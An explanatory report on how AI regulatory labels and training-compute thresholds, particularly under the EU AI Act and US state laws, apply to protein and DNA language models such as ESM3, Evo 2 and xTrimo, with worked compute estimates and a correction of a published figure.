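# How the label "language model" decides which AI safety rules cover multimodal and scientific models

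## What the labels mean and where they came from

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply to categories of models. Statutes, export controls and company safety policies identify these categories with short labels, such as "foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model", and often add a minimum amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model outside the category is usually exempt from the rule's duties, whatever it can do.

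Researchers and legislators settled on most of these terms between 2021 and 2024, when the models that worried them produced mainly text. Developers were already applying the same training methods to proteins, DNA, images, speech and robot movements. Some of the resulting models are called "language models" although they cannot hold a conversation, and some chatbots now do work that used to need a specialist scientific model. Deciding whether a rule covers a given model therefore requires knowing what each term means and what the people who chose it wanted it to cover.

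### How a language model works

A language model is a program trained to predict missing pieces of a sequence. The developer first fixes a vocabulary, the set of basic units that the model can recognise. Each occurrence of a unit in an input is a token. In a chatbot, the tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model receives a sentence as a sequence of them.

Training then needs only raw text. In masked prediction, the training software hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about sprouts with the word before "sprouts" blanked out. In next-token prediction, the model receives only the beginning of a sequence and predicts what follows. *Foundation Models for AI-enabled Biological Design* (Moldwin and Shehu, 2025) describes this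 as learning P(xᵢ | x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability that token xᵢ comes next given all the tokens before it. With either method, the software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions of sequences.

Engineers call the method self-supervised because the right answers come from the data, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Developers can therefore train on as much material as they can collect, and models grow very large. The finished model also contains an internal representation of its material that is useful for many tasks besides filling in blanks. Bommasani and colleagues point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, which could take on a new task from a written description alone, though it had not been specifically trained to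 do so.

A large language model (LLM) is a big model trained mainly on human text and code. Chatbots go through further stages, such as training on people's ratings of their answers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that these later stages customise a model without changing what kind of model it is.

### Language models of proteins and DNA

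The procedure does not require human text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) uses ESM2, a widely used protein model, as an example. Its vocabulary consists of the 20 amino acids, so a protein of 300 amino acids is an input of 300 tokens. The training software hides some of the tokens, and the model fills them in.

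To do this well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution left in the data. For instance, pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Biologists can then use the model, without further training, to score how plausible a sequence is with and without a given mutation. A mutation that makes the sequence much less plausible is more likely to damage the protein's function.

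DNA works the same way, with an alphabet of four bases. It has no spaces or punctuation, so developers of a DNA model must choose whether its tokens are single bases, runs of fixed length, or longer chunks determined by an algorithm. Some biological models, such as ESM2, use masked prediction. Others, such as the protein model ProGen2 and the DNA model Evo, predict the next token, which makes them well suited to generating new sequences.

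The analogy with human language has limits, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Any fluent reader can check a chatbot's grammar, but the rules by which proteins and genomes fit together are largely unknown. A biological model can also process only the symbols in its alphabet. ESM2, for example, cannot assess a change to a DNA base because it has no tokens for DNA bases.

ESM3, the successor to ESM2, shows how literally biologists mean the term "language model". The company EvolutionaryScale announced it in 2024, and *Science* published the paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, in January 2025. According to the company's announcement, *ESM3*, the developers also converted a protein's three-dimensional structure and function into tokens, so each protein becomes parallel strings for sequence, structure and function. The software masks parts of all three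 strings, and the model restores the missing tokens. To produce a new protein, a scientist gives the model wholly or partly masked strings, which it fills in step by step.

The team tried this on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. A first batch of 96 designs included a dim protein unlike any in nature. A second batch of 96, built from the dim protein, included one about as bright as natural ones. It differed from its nearest known relative at 96 of 229 positions. The team estimated that this difference represents 500 million years of natural evolution, the figure in the title.

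The paper's abstract calls ESM3 "a frontier multimodal generative language model". Several of those words have other meanings in AI legislation. In most AI policy, "multimodal" refers to text, pictures and sound, whereas ESM3's modalities are a protein's sequence, structure and function. A 2026 survey of molecular design software, *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, describes ESM3 as "a large language model (LLM) for protein design". That is a defensible description of the method, but it misleads anyone who takes an LLM to be the model behind a chatbot.

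### Foundation model, frontier model and general-purpose AI

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred Stanford University researchers (Bommasani et al.) introduced it for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of later tasks. They called "language model" too narrow because the approach was already being used well beyond language, including on images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it failed to convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before use. They used "foundation" to mean something that other people build on, so that any flaw in it passes to everything built on top.

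They left "broad" undefined, and scientists have since used "foundation model" both more broadly and more narrowly. Moldwin and Shehu apply it to protein, DNA and chemical language models, but note that some researchers treat foundation models and LLMs as the same thing. Cai and colleagues observe that each biological foundation model is foundational mainly within its own kind of data and task. They add that people don't typically call AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, a foundation model, because its developers trained it for one specific task, though scientists frequently use it as one. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* describes PoET-2, a small model with 182 million parameters, and also calls it a "protein language model". Developers choose these names themselves, so a name in a paper's title is weak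 evidence of how a statute would class the model.

The term "frontier model" entered policy in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes an earlier definition by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, but its own definition covers "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues included models that "could" be dangerous because they worried that dangerous abilities arise unpredictably in broad models, and they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

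For that reason the definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a model built to optimise the toxicity of compounds, where the harm is intended or at least foreseeable. They thought targeted regulation would work better for such models. But a foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it into a severe risk within a narrow field. So specialised scientific models were at first deliberately excluded from frontier rules, on the assumption that other rules would cover them.

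An appendix to the same paper covers ways to write the idea into law. Data might count as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a large collection of web text but not weather data. A model that only generates music has a much narrower range of uses than an LLM. A regulator could instead list types of architecture, such as "transformer-based language models" (the transformer is the network design behind most current LLMs), and treat every model of a listed type as a foundation model. The authors found none of these approaches fully satisfying. They also suggested a simple threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

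Industry took up the word "frontier" within weeks. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The models that qualify therefore change as better ones come into wide use. Danger is no longer part of the definition, although tests of high-risk capabilities remain one way to compare models' performance. Companies also use the word descriptively. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, of November 2026, presents Astra as "our new frontier model", and EvolutionaryScale called ESM3 a frontier model for the life sciences, meaning that it led its own field.

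"General-purpose AI" is the European Union's term. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term for models of "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, as opposed to systems built for one purpose, such as scoring job applicants. The phrase was already in drafts of the Act in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues avoided it so that readers would not confuse their concept with the Act's.

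Wang and colleagues compare the competing terms and find no clear consensus. Some legislators distinguish systems that produce "content" from those that produce "predictions". Some researchers prefer the term "generative AI" and define it by components and scale. Wang and colleagues define a general-purpose system by its training, as one built by self-supervision and not trained for any specific task beyond what self-supervision requires. They concede that the line is untidy, since BERT, a Google language model from 2018, fits their definition but does not write fluent text.

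Protein models are even harder to classify. ESM3's training was self-supervised, and biologists use models of its family for many purposes, from predicting the effects of mutations to improving antibodies, but all of them involve proteins. None of these definitions specifies whether breadth within one science counts as generality, and that question often matters most for scientific models.

### Names for biological models

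*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in June 2023, a month before the frontier paper. The term covers systems trained on biological data that "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, wanted to separate these systems from LLMs because they seemed to carry different risks. The examples include RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures, and two protein language models, ProGen2 and Ankh. So from the start, the category included models that their own developers call language models, but treated them as distinct from LLMs.

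Later in 2023, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues quoted the definition word for word in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* but applied it more widely. They count AlphaFold2 as a design tool, although it predicts a protein's structure and does not itself propose new proteins. That is reasonable if "help design" includes checking a design, so the category's scope depends on how broadly "help" is read.

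Two looser terms are used alongside it. "AI-enabled biological tool" includes software that analyses or predicts without designing anything, and Sandbrink already used it for systems that the new term did not cover. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The review also uses the term "biological AI models" and includes LLMs in its account of biological AI. "Biological AI model" is most useful in a narrower sense, for a model trained mainly on biological data for biological tasks. The term then covers both ESM3 and AlphaFold, whether or not either one designs anything.

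Some models already fall between the categories. One is GPT-4b micro, built by OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* describes it as a specialised language model trained on protein sequences from various species and data on how proteins interact.

GPT-6 is a harder case, because OpenAI built it as a general model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, showed that the models design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The laboratory figures come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35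 (10.9%) bound their target, including at least one for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%. In a separate test on nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 redesigned sequences bound. In its preprint, OpenAI calls GPT-6 a "Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology".

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a biological design tool under Sandbrink's definition. It plainly helps to design proteins, but Sandbrink does not specify how much biology a general training set must contain before a model counts as "trained on biological data". A rule based on training data would probably exclude GPT-6.2, while a rule based on ability would include it. Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that LLMs might eventually become better at biological design than specialised tools. The binding tests suggest that they are not better yet, but the gap is small enough that a legal category based on it looks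 fragile.

### Three ways a label takes effect

When a statute defines a label, the duties attached to it apply to every model that fits the definition and to no others. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models work this way, and its stricter tier, for models with "systemic risk", applies only to general-purpose models. A definition can also cover systems its drafters didn't have in mind. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI includes systems that generate content. The bill requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output, a requirement that suits credit scores but makes little sense for an essay written by a chatbot.

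More often, a rule covers a model only if it both fits the label and exceeds a compute threshold. According to Rijo, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. The California law therefore doesn't cover a weather model, however much compute it used, unless it is also a foundation model. Nor does it cover a foundation model trained with less compute than the threshold, however capable it is. The threshold has replaced the "could be dangerous" part of the 2023 definition, because counting operations is easier than judging danger. But whether a model counts as a "foundation" model is still a matter of interpretation.

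A model's label can also determine which reporting threshold applies to it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold for the computing power used to train models mainly on biological sequence data than for other models. Even the lower threshold was far above common practice. Moulange and colleagues calculated that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure model, was trained with at most about 1/270 of that computing power.

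The remaining effect does not depend on a statute. Developers and outside testers test some models for dangerous capabilities because they regard them as frontier models, which are routinely tested. According to Rijo, developers evaluate models against thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release by agreement with the companies. In 2025, OpenAI reported a total of 5,000 hours of such adversarial testing with partners for GPT-5. The company publishes its results in long documents such as the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

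Outside groups follow the same custom. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology and its practical skill. Some of the tasks listed in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* required the chatbot to reproduce published, specialist AI tools for biology and carry out protein-design workflows.

The specialist tools have no such settled routine. Part of the reason, according to Moulange and colleagues, is that biological design tools come from university laboratories and start-ups all over the world, often on small budgets and as free downloads. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 began with seven companies, few enough for a government to convene. A developer can still follow the custom voluntarily. EvolutionaryScale published its own framework with ESM3 and committed to evaluating the risks of its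 models before public release, though nobody outside the company had a standing role in ensuring that it did.

### Models that test the labels

These models sit at different distances from a chatbot, and between them they raise most of the problems of classification.

- ESM3 is the protein model described above. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download a version with 1.4 billion.
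- Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a language model of DNA trained on genomes from across the living world.
- AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them.
- A weather model takes records of the past state of the atmosphere and forecasts the next states, with no human language in its input or output.
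- A text-to-video generator turns a written prompt into a film clip, so it takes in language and produces none.
- A robot-control model takes camera images and an instruction, and puts out movements.
- GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose model of November 2026. It accepts text and images and answers in text, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and it belongs to the family that designed the binding proteins.

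## Counting a model's training compute

It is usually easier to check whether a model exceeds a rule's compute threshold than whether it fits the rule's label. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU uses thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, US rules on investment in Chinese AI use 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and California and New York use 10²⁶. Each threshold is ten times the next lowest, so a rough estimate is often enough to tell which ones a model exceeds.

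An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives official instructions for estimating training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. A provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, may use any method it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and must write down its assumptions. The annex describes two common methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design.

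### Counting from the hardware

The first method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the training run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached.

One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, or 720 million seconds. The Commission takes the A100's peak speed as 300 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying these figures gives 1.08 × 10²³ operations, which the Commission rounds to 10²³. Above that threshold, it may treat an image generator as a general-purpose model. The result depends on the assumed utilisation, since at 46% the same model would fall just below the threshold.

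### Counting from the model's design

The second method needs no hardware records:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

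Two of the Commission's examples show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds 10²³ FLOP, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Developers often train on the same data several times, and D includes these repeats, but some developers report only the number of unique tokens. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters by making 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Putting 61 billion into the formula would give an answer about 160 times too small.

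### What goes into the total

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples made by a model). If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If a provider starts from another model's parameters, it also counts the compute that went into that model.

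This last rule matters in biology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compiled a database of 1,196 biological models in 2026 and found that developers had made 253 of them by fine-tuning existing models.

A provider can leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and adversarial testing
- experiments that improved the model only by teaching the engineers something
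- the training of a "parent" model, when a smaller model learns from its outputs (a process called distillation)
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a chatbot's answers during training
- the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation is the most lenient of these. A small model can gain much of its ability from a parent model far above a threshold and still have a low compute count.

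ESM3 illustrates the rules on synthetic data. EvolutionaryScale trained it partly on protein structures that other models had predicted. Those structures came from public databases, so the compute used to predict them does not count. According to the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the team also built a helper model with 200 million parameters to write extra amino-acid sequences for known structures. If those sequences are not public, the compute used to generate them counts towards the cumulative total but adds almost nothing to it. At one prediction per token, the helper used about 1/1,500 as much compute per token as ESM3 used in training.

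### The sums for the biological models

For the largest version of ESM3, the supplement lists 98.5 billion parameters and 430,000 training steps of about 4.19 million tokens each, or 1.8 trillion tokens in all.

6 × (98.5 × 10⁹) × (1.80 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This matches the developers' own figure. The main text of *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* gives a different token count, 771 billion, but that includes only unique tokens. Using it would produce 4.6 × 10²³, which is less than half the true amount and would wrongly put the model below 10²⁴. The 771 billion also counts sequence, structure and function tokens separately, whereas ESM3 merges them into one unit at each position in the protein before most of the processing begins.

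The team trained **ESM3-open**, the downloadable version with 1.4 billion parameters, for 200,000 steps of about 1.57 million tokens each, or roughly 315 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the supplement lists 2.7 × 10²¹.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training data as 9 trillion DNA base pairs. At one token per base pair, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts the model's compute at about twice that of ESM3, which is consistent with this estimate.

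Tsinghua University and the company BioMap built **xTrimoPGLM-100B** (xTrimo for short), a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. They trained it on a trillion tokens by going roughly five times through a dataset of about 200 billion amino acids. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

For xTrimo it is possible to try the hardware method as well. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from 2024, reports that the developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 14.1 million seconds. With the Commission's assumptions about the A100, the sum is:

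768 × (1.41 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 2.7 times the first answer, well outside the 30% margin. The two would agree if average utilisation had been about 18%, which is plausible if the chips stood idle for part of those five months. The developers may also have trained the model for longer than the trillion tokens imply, since Epoch AI notes that their paper described training as still under way. Start and end dates are a less reliable basis for an estimate than a log of chip use. The choice of method here determines whether the model is above or below 10²⁴. The lower figure is better supported because it depends on a reported token count rather than a guess about utilisation.

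| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | none |
| xTrimo | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²³, 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, largest | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²³, 10²⁴ |

No model in the table comes close to 10²⁵. Evo 2 would need between four and five times its compute to reach that threshold, and ESM3 would need more than nine times. Evo 2 would need about 46 times its compute to reach 10²⁶. ESM3 exceeds 10²⁴ by only 7%, so its place above that threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. The Commission's 30% margin does not apply under US rules, but if the estimate could be off by that much, ESM3 could be on either side of 10²⁴.

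Training compute is harder to estimate for the remaining test models. Asimov Press puts Evo 2 at about 150 times the compute of "AlphaFold", which implies roughly 1.4 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold, but it does not specify a version, so the figure may not apply to AlphaFold 3. The weather model, the video generator and the robot-control model each represent a class of products whose compute varies by developer. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is indirect. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the largest biological training runs were two orders of magnitude smaller than frontier ones, which implies that frontier models were already at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra is newer than the models in that comparison and probably used at least that much.

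### A published error about ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give a very different figure for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They write that it was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that even this version exceeds the Commission's 10²³ threshold by an order of magnitude.

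These numbers cannot all be right, because training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Reaching 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 127 trillion tokens. The developers' paper gives both the 771 billion tokens and the 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's announcement also gives "over" 10²⁴ FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter model. Qureshi and colleagues evidently attributed the largest model's compute to the smallest model, which overstates the open version's compute by a factor of about 400.

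The open version trained for 200,000 steps, so the correct figure for its training compute is 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The supplement also lists a model with 1.4 billion parameters at 6.72 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which could be mistaken for it, but that figure is for a shorter run of 50,000 steps that the team used to compare models of different sizes.

The freely downloadable ESM3 was trained with about 1/37 of the compute needed to reach the lowest threshold. The middle version, at 2.47 × 10²² FLOP, also falls short. Only the largest exceeds 10²³ FLOP, and users can access it only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

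Qureshi and colleagues focused on the open version of ESM3 because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it. They explained its exclusion from the AI Act mainly by the Act's emphasis on human language, but that explanation is incomplete. If the Commission counted protein sequences as language, the largest ESM3 would meet its usual test for a general-purpose model, but the open version still would not, because it was trained with too little compute. Their conclusion that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 therefore still holds, and the case for it is stronger for the open version.

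### Why the formula suits LLMs better than biological models

The European Commission recommends the 6 × P × D formula only for "some dense large language models" built on the transformer design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent LLMs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models P should count only the parameters in use.

The formula also leaves out the computation a transformer uses to compare each token with the others in its input, which grows with the square of the input's length. This is a small part of the total for ESM3, because the model processes at most 2,048 tokens at once, but DNA models often process far longer inputs. A footnote in the guidelines is meant to exclude models for which the omission matters, by requiring the number of parameters to be significantly larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in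 the input. Almost any model passes that test, since even for an input of 131,072 tokens the cut-off is only about 11,000 parameters. The test would be more useful if it compared the input's length with the network's width, meaning how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.

The first Evo model could take an input of that length, 131,072 DNA bases. To reduce the compute this required, its developers replaced much of the transformer with a different kind of layer. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* explains that the model's compute grew almost in proportion to the length of the input. Evo 2 also mixes several kinds of layer, so applying the formula to it goes beyond what the formula was designed for, even though the result agrees with the outside comparison.

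A formula based on parameters and tokens is a worse fit for AlphaFold 2, whose running time grows with the cube of the protein's length, according to the ESM3 supplement. Doubling the length would double the number of tokens but multiply the work by about eight, and the formula cannot account for that difference. For such models, and for image generators like the Commission's example, hardware records are a better basis for estimating training compute.

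Outsiders often have neither kind of record. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset of its 1,196 models, which it attributes partly to the variety of designs. The estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed the Commission assumes, a single A100 chip would perform 10¹⁷ FLOP in about eleven minutes.

Training compute for the largest biological sequence models has grown more slowly than the earlier trend suggested. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used for biological sequence models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would have gone from xTrimo's 6 × 10²³ operations in 2023 to more than 10²⁶ in 2026. In 2026 they were still at about 10²⁴, and Epoch AI thought the supply of good data was limiting the field more than the supply of compute.

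## Testing a model against the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of duties for companies that develop AI models. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

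Only the stricter tier deals with dangerous capabilities, and it covers only general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A biological AI model that does not count as general-purpose is therefore outside both tiers, whatever its capabilities.

### The definition in the Act

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model mainly by its abilities. The model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other developers must be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data but does not require it.

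The article gives no measure for "significant", "wide" or "distinct". Some help comes from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves. Two of them bear on the definition:

- Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality".
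- Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a GPAI model, because they can flexibly produce content such as text, audio, images or video.

ESM3 fits recital 98 on an ordinary reading. Even its smallest version is large enough, and EvolutionaryScale trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives less support for including ESM3 because none of the content it lists is biological, though "such as" leaves the list open. Qureshi and colleagues take recital 99 as a sign that the legislators were thinking of models that work with human language. They also checked recital 97, one of the few other places where "generality" appears, and found that it only restates the definition.

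### The Commission's criterion

A company cannot easily check whether its model has "significant generality". The European Commission considered listing the necessary capabilities and tasks, but decided that GPAI models were too varied for that. Paragraph 17 of its guidelines instead contains what it calls an indicative criterion. A model should normally count as a GPAI model if:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
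- it can generate language (as text or audio), or can turn text into images or video.

The compute condition is meant to express recital 98 as a single number, because 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The match is not exact, since ESM3's open version has more than a billion parameters but was trained with far less compute. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and may add benchmark results later.

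The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation in 2025. Its earlier list of reference examples included several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission dropped these models because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it thought they did not represent the models the Act should cover. Many biological models come from similar institutions.

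Paragraph 19 explains the choice of modalities. The Commission treats language as a sign of broad capabilities because models that generate it can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in its view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because varied visual output can serve many tasks. Two footnotes add that "text" includes computer code and "audio" includes speech.

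Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in either direction because both conditions are proxies. A model that meets the criterion is not a GPAI model if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is still a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it is general and can do a wide range of tasks.

### The examples the Commission rules out

The guidelines give one example of a model in scope, a text model trained on a broad range of material with 10²⁴ FLOP. They give nine that are out of scope. One is a text model trained with only 10²² FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks. The other eight all used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

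- **Speech and sound.** Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, generate songs or generate sound effects all produce some form of language, so they meet the criterion. The Commission excludes them if they can do only that narrow job.
- **Image repair.** The Commission treats models that sharpen images or fill in missing parts the same way. It counts them as meeting the criterion because they generate images, although paragraph 17 mentions only text-to-image models.
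- **Games and physical systems.** Models that play chess or video games, and models of weather patterns or physical systems, generate none of the listed kinds of output. They fail the criterion, and the Commission treats their narrowness as confirmation.

All eight models were "trained specifically" for one purpose, and the Commission excludes each only if it can do just a narrow set of tasks. The examples therefore do not exclude whole fields of science. They also include no model that fails the criterion but qualifies anyway, a gap that matters for biology.

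An ordinary weather model is clearly not a general-purpose AI model under the Act. Its developer may have used far more than 10²³ FLOP, but it fails the modality condition because its output is a forecast of temperatures, pressures and winds. The exception for broad models does not apply either, because it does only one kind of job. The answer would be less certain for a model of the atmosphere that other developers had adapted to many different tasks, because the Commission's conclusion depends on the model being narrow.

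### The systemic-risk tier

A GPAI model can enter the stricter tier in two ways under Article 51. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a GPAI model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a GPAI model below that threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

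A provider that expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training has finished. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it considers that such a model still poses risks the provider must manage. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

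Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Qureshi and colleagues point out that its examples of input and output types include biological sequences. They find the same concern in recital 110, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons.

A model must be a GPAI model before it can be designated as posing systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only dangers from highly capable GPAI models. A model that works only with biological sequences could meet a designation criterion and still be ineligible.

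### The exemption for research

Article 2(6) exempts some research models from the Act, but two accounts differ on how broad its effect is. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) describes a narrow exemption for models developed solely for scientific research. On that view, it does not cover the largest ESM3 model, which EvolutionaryScale offers commercially. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) says that biological models used for scientific research and development remain largely outside the Act's practical reach, even when they are within its scope.

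The two versions differ on whether the exemption depends on the developer's purpose or the user's. Hopkins's version is safer for a commercial developer to follow. Most users of protein models are doing research of some kind, so an exemption based on use would cover almost all of these models, including those sold for profit.

Academic developers have two further arguments that the Act does not cover their models. First, Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Second, a developer places a model on the EU market only when it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". However, a free download can count as commercial activity, and being based outside the EU does not exempt a developer.

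This condition is easy to apply to the largest ESM3 because its developer, EvolutionaryScale, is a company. It is harder to apply to Evo 2 because the Arc Institute is a research organisation and gives the model away. The same question affects much of the field. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that academic organisations helped develop 85% of the 383 models they checked.

### Results for the test models

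The table assumes that each developer has placed its model on the EU market and that no research exemption applies.

| Model | Over 10²³ FLOP? | Generates a listed kind of output? | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | no | only if protein sequences are language | outside, unless paragraph 20 applies |
| ESM3, largest | yes | only if protein sequences are language | outside, unless paragraph 20 applies or "language" includes proteins |
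| Evo 2, largest | yes | only if DNA sequences are language | outside, unless paragraph 20 applies or "language" includes DNA |
| Weather model | depends on the developer | no | outside |
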